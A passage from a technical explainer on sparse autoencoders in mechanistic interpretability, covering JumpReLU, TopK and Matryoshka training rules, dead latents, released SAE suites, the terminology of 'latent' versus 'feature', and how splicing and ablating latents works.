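If the 0.3 is only interference, plain ReLU still keeps it. Lowering the biases removes it but also makes all the other values too small. JumpReLU removes it and leaves the other values unchanged. TopK removes the 0.9 too, which is a mistake if the 0.9 reflects a real feature and an improvement if it is interference. We can't tell which it is from the numbers alone.

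Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, trained them with a penalty of λ times L0. This brings back the problem that the L1 penalty was meant to avoid. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing for a given token, and occasionally switches a latent on or off abruptly, so the loss for one token has no useful slope. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss changes smoothly. Its slope with respect to θᵢ is

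(Gᵢ − λ) × pᵢ

where pᵢ measures how often the pre-activation falls right at the threshold. Gᵢ is the average amount of squared error that the latent removes in those borderline cases if it is active. When Gᵢ is smaller than λ, borderline activations cost more than they contribute, and training raises the threshold. When Gᵢ is larger, training lowers it.

For a single direction that the encoder measures exactly, a latent active at the threshold θ reduces the squared error by θ² but adds λ to the penalty. The threshold settles where these are equal, at θ = √λ, so λ = 0.64 would give the 0.8 in the table. Under the L1 penalty, the same λ would instead subtract 0.32 from every active latent.

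In practice, training estimates the slope from pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold. A very narrow window contains too few examples and gives noisy estimates, while a wide one includes examples that are not close to the threshold.

On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at the same sparsity, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs. These results come from the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs. In its tests with human raters and automated scoring, randomly chosen latents from all three designs were about equally interpretable. The choice among these newer rules therefore seems to affect how efficiently the code describes the activations more than how understandable a typical latent is.

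TopK and JumpReLU produce more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the latents in a 131,000-latent autoencoder. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) added a penalty on such frequent latents and eliminated them.

### Matryoshka SAEs

All these rules favour codes with few active latents, but the sparsest code is sometimes misleading. Suppose a language model represents a comma as p + c, where p is a direction for punctuation in general and c is a perpendicular direction for what is specific to commas. A dictionary with one latent for p and another for c must use both on every comma.

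But the autoencoder can use one latent instead of two by changing the comma latent's direction to a mixture of p and c, so that it rebuilds the whole vector by itself. L0 falls from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.4λ. The other latent still responds to full stops and semicolons, but no longer to commas. If someone labelled it "punctuation" after looking at its strongest examples, the label would be wrong for commas, one of the most common punctuation marks. Researchers call this feature absorption.

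Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, make absorption more costly. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points, m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ. The reconstruction loss is the sum of the losses from using only the first m₁ latents, only the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary:

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the first mⱼ latents. The early latents take part in every term, so they tend to learn broad patterns that help on many tokens.

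If the smallest group contains the punctuation latent but not the comma latent, it has to rebuild commas without the comma latent. Its squared error on a comma is 2 when the punctuation latent is inactive and 1 when that latent is active at strength 1. Training on the small group's loss therefore favours keeping the punctuation latent active on commas, even though the full dictionary could rebuild them without it.

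*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on artificial data in which specific features appear only together with a more general one. In a standard autoencoder with exactly the right number of latents, the general latent switched off whenever a specific one was active. A Matryoshka SAE of the same size avoided this problem.

Results on a real model are good but less clean. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in SAEBench tests on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. They also had less feature splitting, in which one broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, but neither problem went away completely.

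### Dead latents

A latent that is never active contributes nothing to any reconstruction. It also usually gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so training cannot make it useful again. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has been inactive for the last 10 million tokens.

Dead latents were a serious problem when researchers first built very large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that up to 90% of latents could die without steps to prevent it. They also cited an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents waste computation and make reconstruction worse because they leave the dictionary effectively much smaller.

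Bricken and colleagues had dealt with dead latents by resampling, or periodically giving them new weights. Gao and colleagues instead started each encoder row as a copy of the matching decoder direction, so that every latent initially responds to the pattern it writes. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains a set of dead latents to rebuild the error left over by the normal reconstruction. This gives dead latents a gradient again and directs them towards what the live latents fail to reconstruct.

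With these measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in their largest autoencoder, though that is still more than a million of its 16 million latents. It was trained on GPT-4 activations. *Qwen-Scope* used the same auxiliary loss, with a weight of 1/32, and had a negligible number of dead latents in almost all its autoencoders, whose dictionaries are far smaller.

### The scale of released autoencoders

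The GPT-4 autoencoder took 40 billion tokens to train. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Doubling the number of latents therefore takes about 57% more tokens. Each token also requires about twice as much computation, so the total computation roughly triples. Larger language models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active latents.

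Few academic groups can afford this, so much of the field relies on autoencoders that companies release. Gemma Scope, from 2024, contains more than 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 if versions with different sparsity levels are counted separately. The 400 have over 30 million latents in total, although many of those latents probably overlap. Lieberum and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion tokens and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. The project used over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3.

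Google DeepMind (2025) released a successor in December 2025, covering every layer of the Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026 with 544 autoencoders, two for each layer of seven models, all trained on the residual stream. In concurrent work, He, Wang and colleagues (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained a smaller suite on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3. Unlike the other suites, theirs used a public dataset, which makes the training easier to reproduce.

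| Suite | Language models | Latents per autoencoder | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU, with Matryoshka training |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7 to 35 billion | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK, with k = 50 or 100 |
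| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion | 16,000 to 65,000 | JumpReLU |

The newer suites mostly extend the method to more models and layers. Their dictionaries are no larger than Gemma Scope's and far smaller than the GPT-4 autoencoder's, which has 16 million latents.

No single design is standard in 2026, but TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU have largely replaced the plain L1 version. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses BatchTopK throughout. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe squared error plus an auxiliary loss for dead latents as the standard setting. They compare TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with their own design, in which a specific latent can be active only if a more general parent latent is active too. New designs may not bring much further improvement, however. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less excited about architecture research than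 about using autoencoders to study large circuits and debug strange model behaviour.

Better scores for reconstruction and sparsity do not guarantee a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that sparse reconstruction is easier with a larger dictionary, because there are more directions to choose from for each token. An autoencoder with infinitely many latents could rebuild every activation vector perfectly with only one latent active at a time.

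In a plane, for example, a dictionary of 360 directions, one for each degree, has a direction within half a degree of every possible vector. A single active latent can therefore rebuild any vector with an error of less than 1% of its length. In the pentagon network from the first section, this dictionary would accurately rebuild inputs in which features 1 and 2 are both active, which a dictionary of the five true directions could not do with one latent. But its latents would just be evenly spaced directions, and you could not tell from them that the data came from five features. Gao and colleagues call the infinite version "completely structure-less and uninteresting", although no autoencoder could score better on both reconstruction and sparsity.

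## Why are the units of the code called latents?

A dictionary of 360 evenly spaced directions can describe data that come from only five features. To say this clearly, we need one word for what the autoencoder learns and another for what the language model represents. Many papers use "feature" for both. Since 2024, "latent" has been the main alternative for the units of the autoencoder. The word is older than sparse autoencoders, though, and authors do not all use it for the same thing.

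### Latent variables

In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. For example, researchers estimate people's mathematical ability from their answers to test questions.

Causal representation learning, which looks for the causes behind data, uses the word in this sense. Its researchers assume that latent factors z exist and generate the observations x through some function g, so that x = g(z). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the field's central question as whether the observations are enough to recover those factors. Even when they are, the order and scale of the factors typically remain undetermined.

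An autoencoder's encoder computes z from x, and its decoder serves as g. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, follow the usual convention and call this hidden vector the latent representation of x. Training only requires that z be sufficient for rebuilding x, so z need not reflect hidden causes of x, even though the name suggests that it does. The copying solution described earlier, which splits each neuron in two, also has a latent representation in this sense. The vector z is hidden only in the sense that it is neither the input nor the output of the network, and a researcher can print out every entry.

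Papers on sparse autoencoders adopted this vocabulary and shortened it. Gao and colleagues define an autoencoder with "n latent dimensions" and call their largest one a "16 million latent autoencoder". *Latent Terms* (2026), which applies the method to search models, uses both "latent dimensions" and "latent features".

The older meaning is still used alongside the new one. Bricken and colleagues justify the sparsity rule partly by a long-standing hypothesis that many latent variables in the world are sparse. These variables, such as whether a text is about chemistry, would exist even if nobody had trained an autoencoder.

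### Three meanings of "feature"

Bricken and colleagues use "feature" both for a dictionary direction and for something the language model represents, as in the hypothesis that a model has more features than neurons. But they trained autoencoders on the same MLP layer and chose how many "features" each one had, from 512 to 131,072. The number of features that the language model represents, if there is a definite number, was the same every time.

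Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, in *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, separates three meanings:

1. A property of the input. For example, being in English is a feature of this text.
2. The pattern of activity that a network uses to represent such a property. A network might represent the fact that a text is in English with a linear feature in layer 32.
3. An element of the dictionary that a method such as a sparse autoencoder produces, as in "feature 3242 in our SAE".

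Researchers hope that features in the third sense correspond to features in the second. Smith objects that using one word for both is sloppy at best, and at worst "begging the question" of whether the autoencoder's units are interpretable or useful. If every dictionary direction is a feature by definition, then any autoencoder has found features of the model, including the one with 360 evenly spaced directions and one that nobody has trained. Smith therefore keeps "feature" for the first two senses and uses "SAE latent" for the third.

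Using "feature" for both meanings can make authors contradict themselves. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant to the concept it represents, but elsewhere in the same survey they write that many of the features an autoencoder extracts "may be non-causal or illusory". By their own definition, something non-causal is not a feature. They presumably mean that many latents do not correspond to features, which is a reasonable claim and fits their definition. Cao and colleagues describe "feature 3098" of one of their autoencoders, which is active on 20% of test tokens and has no apparent meaning. It is odd to call this a feature rather than a latent for which nobody has found a corresponding feature.

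Smith's team had already adopted the new wording in the Gemma Scope report, without much explanation. There, Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions latents to distinguish them from the "conceptual features" hypothesised to make up the model's activation vectors. They acknowledge in a footnote that earlier work normally used "feature" for both. Two of the three papers they cite as examples, which introduced Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, came from the same team, so the researchers were also changing their own usage. The change was incomplete, since they still refer to "more than 30 million learned features" in the introduction.

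Under Smith's proposal, "feature" can still mean either a property of the text or the model's representation of that property. A text can have a property that the model does not represent, such as containing a prime number of letters. Two papers that make the same distinction between features and latents define "feature" differently. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) defines it as a "ground-truth concept the model operates on". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a property of the model's representations or behaviour.

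### The case for the looser usage

In machine learning generally, a feature is a number that describes an input. A program that predicts house prices might use floor area and age as features. Peng and colleagues likewise define a feature as "one of many numerical values used to represent an input". In a sparse autoencoder, they take a feature to be the activation that "a single latent neuron" computes. They use "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably, depending on context.

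They use a different word, "concept", for a qualitative characteristic, described in ordinary language, that an input may or may not have. A feature is interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This definition is not circular, because calling a number a feature implies nothing about its meaning. The claim that a feature is interpretable still needs evidence.

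Peng and colleagues therefore make much the same distinction as Smith, but in different words. Their "feature" is close to his "latent", and their "concept" is close to his first meaning of "feature". They have no separate word for the model's representation of a concept. One application they recommend is searching for concepts that predict how many people click on a headline. The missing word matters little there, because such concepts are useful whether or not the language model relies on them. But they also recommend sparse autoencoders for finding out what a model represents when it does addition. The missing word matters more in that case, because the aim is to learn whether an interpretable unit of the autoencoder corresponds to something in the model.

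Another argument for the looser usage is that "feature" was never meant to imply much theory. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* lists four things that interpretability researchers call features: individual neurons, directions in activation space, elements of an autoencoder's dictionary, and components of circuits, the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour. The third use is now dominant. Researchers can intervene on all four. On this account, the ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis, and researchers can call something a feature without claiming that hidden factors lie behind the data.

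Bricken and colleagues are explicitly neutral on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", although they think their results suggest that features have some existence beyond individual models. But this neutrality is a better argument for using two words than one, because if we don't know whether the units of the autoencoder match the units of the model, we need to be able to talk about them separately.

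### What "latent" refers to

"Latent" is ambiguous too. Lieberum and colleagues define latents as directions, but in the next paragraph they discuss which latents are active. A direction is the same for every token, so it cannot be active on one and inactive on another. Gao and colleagues often mean a coordinate of z, as when their TopK rule keeps "the k largest latents". But they must mean directions when they imagine an autoencoder whose latents are spread densely through activation space. He and colleagues use "the sparse latent" for the whole vector of latent activations, so a token has one latent in their usage, rather than the thousands of mostly inactive latents it has in the others'.

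The clearest definition is in the glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which defines a latent as the encoder-decoder pair for one element of the dictionary, "a learned feature of the SAE rather than a feature of the data". Suvorikova and colleagues write the pair as (hⱼ, dⱼ), where hⱼ(x) is the latent's activation on input x and dⱼ is its direction.

Describing a latent requires both its direction and when it is active, because neither determines the other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even when reconstruction is perfect, it is possible for two latents to have identical directions and never be active together, or to have perpendicular directions and always be active together.

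For the first case, suppose that two latents write to the same direction, but one is active only in English text and the other only in French text. Together they contribute what a single latent active in both languages would. Someone who compared only their directions would conclude that they were duplicates, even though they are never active on the same text.

For the second case, suppose that every activation vector is a positive multiple of (1, 1), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The decoder then rebuilds (3, 3) as

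3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (3, 3)

The two latents have the same activation on every token, so nobody could tell them apart from their activations, although their directions are perpendicular.

Under the TopK rule, the function hⱼ depends partly on the rest of the autoencoder, because whether a latent is active also depends on how large the other latents' pre-activations are. If someone copied a latent's encoder row, bias and direction into another TopK autoencoder, the copy could be active on different tokens.

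The most confusing use of "latent" is for the language model's own activation vector. Gao and colleagues measure what happens when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the "residual stream latent", and Cao and colleagues call the autoencoder's input "the hidden latent of the model". In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to find differences between two collections of images. They use "latent" for the vector that an image-recognition network produces, which the autoencoder then turns into a sparse code. In Gemma Scope, the latents are the units of the sparse code.

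Both usages are correct. A language model's hidden vectors are latent representations of its input text, and the autoencoder's code z is a latent representation of one of those vectors, x. A phrase like "the latent space" could therefore refer to either representation, so readers have to check which network an author means.

### Neurons, atoms and concepts

Other authors avoid "latent" or combine it with another word. Bricken and colleagues usually say "features", but when they discuss training they call the hidden units neurons and describe "resampling" the dead ones. This is technically correct, since a hidden unit with input weights, a bias and a ReLU is a neuron of the autoencoder. But it is confusing, because the method was developed to deal with the language model's neurons being poor units of analysis, and "neuron 512 responds to Arabic" could refer to either network.

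"Latent neuron", the term in Peng and colleagues' definition, reduces this risk. It means the same as "latent" in the sense of a hidden unit. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) also use it, along with "SAE neuron", in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, but they often just write "neuron".

"Atom" comes from dictionary learning, where it means one element of the dictionary. Its advantage is that it refers only to the direction, but it suggests something indivisible. A commenter on Smith's article objected to it for this reason, citing feature splitting, but conceded that physical atoms are "not very atomic" either. Researchers can also train a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls the second autoencoder's units meta-latents.

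Some authors define features as indivisible. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review that calls the notion of a feature "central yet elusive", describes features as fundamental units of representation that cannot be separated into simpler factors. By this definition, we can't call a dictionary direction a feature until someone has shown that it does not break down further.

Calling a unit a "concept" assumes the most, because it gives the unit a meaning before anyone has checked that it has one. Flora and colleagues do this when they call the same hidden unit "neuron j" and "concept j". Many units have no recognisable meaning. Lanza and colleagues examined the first 5,000 of an autoencoder's 131,072 units, and asked another model to propose concepts for them from the five images and five texts that activated each one most. This produced 2,893 concepts, so at least two-fifths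 of the units had none. Some of those units may have a meaning that so few examples did not reveal.

Authors also disagree about whether a concept needs a description in words. Peng and colleagues identify concepts by such descriptions. Barez and colleagues treat a concept as a distinct unit of information that can be reused in different contexts, and they allow that a model may have concepts that people have no words for.

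| Term | What it refers to | Who uses it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | a dictionary direction | Lieberum and colleagues; Bolik and colleagues |
| Latent | one coordinate of the sparse code | Gao and colleagues |
| Latent | a hidden unit, as an encoder-decoder pair | Suvorikova and colleagues; *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* |
| Latent | the whole sparse code | He and colleagues |
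| Latent | the activation vector of the original model | Flora and colleagues; Cao and colleagues; sometimes Gao and colleagues |
| Neuron, latent neuron | a hidden unit | Bricken and colleagues; Peng and colleagues; Lanza and colleagues |
| Feature | a dictionary direction | Bricken and colleagues |
| Feature | the number a hidden unit computes | Peng and colleagues |
| Feature | a property of the input, or the model's representation of it | Smith |
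| Atom | a dictionary direction | researchers in dictionary learning |
| Concept | a hidden unit | Flora and colleagues |
| Concept | a characteristic described in words | Peng and colleagues |
| Concept | a reusable unit of information, with or without a name | Barez and colleagues |

### One sentence in two vocabularies

The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and researchers at Anthropic used it to make a chatbot bring up the bridge constantly. In the looser vocabulary, one might report the discovery like this:

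*The model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature.*

This could just mean that some unit of the autoencoder is active on text about the bridge, which a researcher can establish by running text through the language model and the autoencoder and looking at the activations. It could also mean that the language model itself represents the bridge, which is a claim about a different network and needs different evidence.

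Smith would instead say something like this:

*The model has a linear representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, and latent i recovers it.*

There are several claims here, and the autoencoder's activations alone do not establish all of them. The word "recovers" is not neutral, because it implies that there was something to recover. If a researcher has only looked at which texts activate the latent, the safest claim is "latent i is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge".

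*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* applies a distinction from the philosophy of science to the same problem. An explanation is ontologically faithful if it describes what is really there, and instrumentally adequate if it works for some purpose, such as predicting or controlling behaviour. The paper argues that much interpretability research implicitly claims ontological faithfulness but demonstrates only instrumental adequacy. A latent that helps to control a chatbot is instrumentally adequate, but its usefulness does not show whether the model has a single representation of the bridge.

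Separating the terms leaves three questions, which Smith illustrates with numbers.

**Does the feature exist?** The question here is whether the network has any localised representation of numbers. Researchers can investigate this without a sparse autoencoder, either by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, or by changing the activations and observing the effect. But they have to decide what would count as a representation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites one study in which probes also learned random labels, and another in which a probe's accuracy on a property did not track the property's importance to the model's task. An accurate probe is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the property.

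The form of a representation includes its location in the network, its number of dimensions and possibly some geometric structure. For example, a model could represent numbers along a line, with larger numbers further out, or place their last digits around a circle.

Whether a latent captures a given feature depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. A larger dictionary, another layer or a different sparsity rule could change the result.

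The answers can differ. If a model places last digits around a circle, several latents might each cover part of it, and no single latent would capture the feature. A latent could also respond to the bridge every time but have a direction that mixes the bridge with landmarks in general, like the comma latent in the previous section. If a dictionary has no latent for numbers, the model may still represent them.

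### Usage in 2026

Papers from 2026 do not share a standard term for the autoencoder's units. Some still call them "features" without comment. For example, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) calls each row of the decoder matrix an "SAE feature" and says it can be interpreted as a concept. Others use both "latent" and "feature" for the same unit. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), each latent corresponds to a "feature direction", and its activation is the strength of "feature j".

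Authors who define the terms carefully also sometimes mix them up. Bolik and colleagues reserve "feature" for the model's concepts in a footnote on their first page, but in the abstract on the same page they draw a conclusion about "SAE features". Suvorikova and colleagues define both terms in their first paragraph, but later call distributions over latents "feature distributions".

The older word, "feature", persists partly because several established names contain it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) analyses 425,984 units of the Gemma Scope autoencoders and calls them latents, but it calls circuits built from them "feature circuits" because researchers commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses. The terms "feature splitting" and "feature absorption" also describe things that happen to latents. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*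 defines feature splitting entirely in terms of latents.

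## How does the latent space differ from the model's activation space?

The activation space belongs to the language model, while the latent space is the autoencoder's space of sparse codes, with one axis for each latent. Authors use "latent space" for both, but here it means only the autoencoder's space. The table compares the two for the residual stream of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using the autoencoders that Lieberum and colleagues trained on it.

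| | Activation vector | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| What computes it | the language model, every time it runs | the autoencoder's encoder, from the activation vector |
| Number of dimensions | 2,304 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 |
| Non-zero entries | practically all | about 100 of 16,384 (0.6%) |
| Allowed signs | positive and negative | zero or positive |
| Meaning of one coordinate | none guaranteed | how strongly one latent is active, which often tracks a recognisable pattern |

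The smallest of these autoencoders has 7 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and the largest has 455 times as many. The figure of 100 comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which used the 16,384-latent autoencoder whose L0 was closest to 100 at each layer. The latents mentioned earlier that are active on over 10% of tokens are active far more often than this average. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls them "dense".

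The last row of the table follows from how the two vectors are used. Nothing ties a meaning to a particular coordinate of the residual stream, because a rotated version would work equally well. The latents in a sparse code can be renumbered without harm, but a rotation that mixed them would turn most of the zeros into other numbers, many of them negative, and the code would no longer be sparse. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, write that positions in a code generally mean something, unlike positions in an activation vector. Sparsity makes this possible but doesn't guarantee that any given latent has a meaning.

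### Cones, distances and angles

Suppose that latents 3, 17 and 40 are the only ones active on a token. The reconstruction is then

x̂ = b + z₃d₃ + z₁₇d₁₇ + z₄₀d₄₀

where the three latent activations can be any positive numbers. As they vary, the reconstruction sweeps out a cone with its tip at b. A different set of active latents gives a different cone, and every reconstruction lies somewhere in the union of these cones.

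In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, the cones for one active latent are three rays. The cones for two active latents are three 120-degree wedges, which together cover the plane. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, but if at most 100 latents are active, each cone has at most 100. The cones are extremely numerous, but together they have no volume, just as any finite number of rays in a plane has no area. An activation vector that lies outside the cones can't be reconstructed exactly, however good the encoder is.

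The decoder is affine, so the average of two codes decodes to the average of their reconstructions. But if the two codes have different active latents, their average can have up to twice as many, so it is often not sparse and the encoder would usually not produce it. A JumpReLU encoder also leaves a gap near the tip of each cone, because each latent's activation is either zero or above its threshold.

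Distances and angles also differ between the two spaces. The vectors 2d₁ and 2d₂ from the three-direction example have a cosine similarity of −0.5 and are 3.46 apart in activation space. Their codes, (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0 and are 2.83 apart in latent space.

To see why, take two reconstructions with codes z and z′ and subtract b from each. Their dot product is the sum, over all pairs of latents i and j, of

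zᵢ × z′ⱼ × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The dot product of the codes includes only the terms in which i and j are the same latent, so overlaps between different latents affect the angle in activation space but not in latent space. Since latent activations are never negative, two codes can never point in opposite directions.

Searching for similar texts or clustering them can therefore give different results in the two spaces. Two tokens might activate two different latents whose directions are almost parallel, such as the latents for kinds of base64 mentioned earlier. The tokens' activation vectors could then be close together even though their codes share no active latent. A tiny change in an activation vector can also push a latent over a threshold of 0.8, so that its activation jumps from 0 to just above 0.8. Codes that are some distance apart can also decode to the same vector, as (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2,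 1) do.

The length of the activation vector also affects the latents more than it affects the computation inside the model's attention and MLP layers. Each of these layers rescales its input to a standard size before using it, which removes most of the information about length. The encoder takes a dot product, so a longer vector produces larger latent activations even if it points in the same direction. Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that this wastes latents on detecting a quantity the model doesn't use. They replaced the dot product with a learned blend of cosine similarity and length. Training could have recovered the ordinary dot product but never did, and at equal reconstruction quality the latents matched recognisable concepts far more often, though not for every task or depth. Length still affects the model as a whole, because each layer adds its output to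 the residual stream at its original size, so the same output changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's.

### What activates a latent and what it writes

Each latent has an encoder row, which detects a pattern, and a decoder direction, which adds that pattern to the reconstruction. The two could be identical if all the decoder directions were perpendicular. When the directions overlap, a good encoder row has to be angled away from the other latents' directions so that it doesn't respond to their patterns.

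Take a dictionary with only two directions:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

If latent 1 uses d₁ as its encoder row, its value on x = d₂ is 0.6, but it should be zero. With the row (1, −0.75), its value is correctly 1 on d₁ and 0 on d₂. This row is at an angle of 37 degrees to d₁ (a cosine similarity of 0.8). An exact solution exists because there are only as many latents as dimensions. With three directions in a plane, as we saw earlier, no encoder row gives the correct value in every case.

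The two vectors are not interchangeable. Someone who used d₁ to detect the first pattern would pick up interference from the second. Someone who added the encoder row to an activation vector, hoping to write the first pattern, would do something else too, because

(1, −0.75) = 1.56d₁ − 0.94d₂

This adds too much of the first direction and subtracts almost a full unit of the second.

Trained autoencoders show the same effect. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. The similarity was higher for latents whose directions were further from all the others, which fits the two-direction example. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found an average of about 0.8 for the Gemma Scope autoencoders on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, falling to about 0.55 in early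 layers. The values for autoencoders on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were well below Gemma's. In Gemma Scope, each encoder row starts out as a copy of its decoder direction, so training introduced the angle between them.

A latent can have the right direction and still almost never be active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how this can happen in a TopK autoencoder. The latent's decoder direction matches a known feature, but when the feature is present, enough other latents have larger pre-activations that this one is set to zero. A researcher who only compared directions would conclude that the autoencoder had recovered the feature. The paper says that only an intervention can distinguish this case from one where the feature has been recovered. This seems too strong, since one could also check how often the latent is active on inputs known to contain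 the feature.

### Splicing the autoencoder into the model

The language model never computes the code. It passes x to the next layer and would run the same without the autoencoder. Papers often obscure this to save words. Solinsky and Pakhomov, for example, write that the model "places" a symbol on a token, after explaining that this is shorthand for a latent being active when their autoencoder encodes the model's vector for that token.

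If the model doesn't compute latents, a researcher who wants to test a latent's effect has to insert it into the model's computation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, do this by writing the activation vector as

x = x̂ + e

where e is the reconstruction error. The procedure, called splicing, has four steps:

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and take the activation vector x.
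2. Compute the code z and the reconstruction x̂, and save e = x − x̂.
3. Replace x with x̂ + e. This is the same vector, so the model's output does not change.
4. Change one or more latent activations, decode the new code, add the saved e, and let the model continue from there.

If step 4 sets the activation of latent i to zero, the model receives

x′ = b + (the sum of zⱼdⱼ over every latent j except i) + e

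The first two terms are the old reconstruction without latent i's contribution, so

x′ = (x̂ − zᵢdᵢ) + e = x − zᵢdᵢ

Subtracting one latent's contribution from the model's original activation vector leaves the rest of the vector intact. If the latent is inactive on this token, zᵢ is zero and the subtraction changes nothing.

The result no longer contains the rest of the reconstruction. The experiment is therefore usable even with an autoencoder that reconstructs poorly, but a clear effect is not evidence of good reconstruction.

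Researchers also make other changes that are easy to confuse with this one. The table shows four of them applied to x = d₁ + d₂ from the three-direction example. The encoder in that example gives x the code (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the error is e = 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂.

| Change | What the model receives | In the example, with i = 1, c = 2 and α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero latent i and keep e | x − zᵢdᵢ | 0.5d₁ + d₂ |
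| Zero latent i and drop e | x − zᵢdᵢ − e | 0.5d₂ |
| Set latent i to c and keep e | x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ | 2.5d₁ + d₂ |
| Add the direction by hand | x + αdᵢ | 3d₁ + d₂ |

In the first row, half of d₁ remains because the encoder underestimated its strength and left that half in the error, e. If zeroing a latent has little effect on the model, this may be because e still carries much of the same information.

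If we remove a latent and also drop the error e, any damage could come from losing the latent or from losing what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. One way to separate the two is to compare the result with a run that uses x̂ instead of x. Delisle and Tan (2026) measure a latent's importance this way in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. This comparison can still give a different answer from keeping e, because the later layers are nonlinear and start from a different vector.

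Adding a direction by hand does not use the encoder. The researcher chooses the strength α, and the latent doesn't have to be active in the text or relevant to it. If the researcher then runs the encoder on the result, latent i can rise by an amount other than α, and other latents can change too. For example, if x = 2d₁, adding 2d₂ changes the code from (2, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), so latent 2 rises by only 1 and latent 1 falls by half.

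Zeroing a latent can also cause damage that is poor evidence of what the latent represents. Delisle and Tan studied groups of latents that jointly rebuild one very strong direction in the residual stream. Each latent also contributes to other directions, and these contributions can cancel within the group, so removing one latent leaves the others' contributions uncancelled. In four models, they removed only the part of each important latent's contribution that lay outside the strong direction. This reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole contribution, which is consistent with zeroing causing damage mostly by disrupting the cancellation.

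The amount of information left in the error varies by layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* spliced an autoencoder into the residual stream after each of Gemma 2's 26 layers. On the paper's prompts, e held 6% of the variance at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. The paper kept each layer's error fixed at its value from the original run. If a change at one layer affects a part of x that a later autoencoder does not capture, the fixed error stops that effect from going further. Experiments on latents in several layers can therefore miss part of the model's response.

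### How much worse does the model get?

To test how much the reconstruction loses, researchers leave out e by replacing x with x̂ on every token. They then run the rest of the model and measure how much its loss rises. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The increase is often called the downstream loss.

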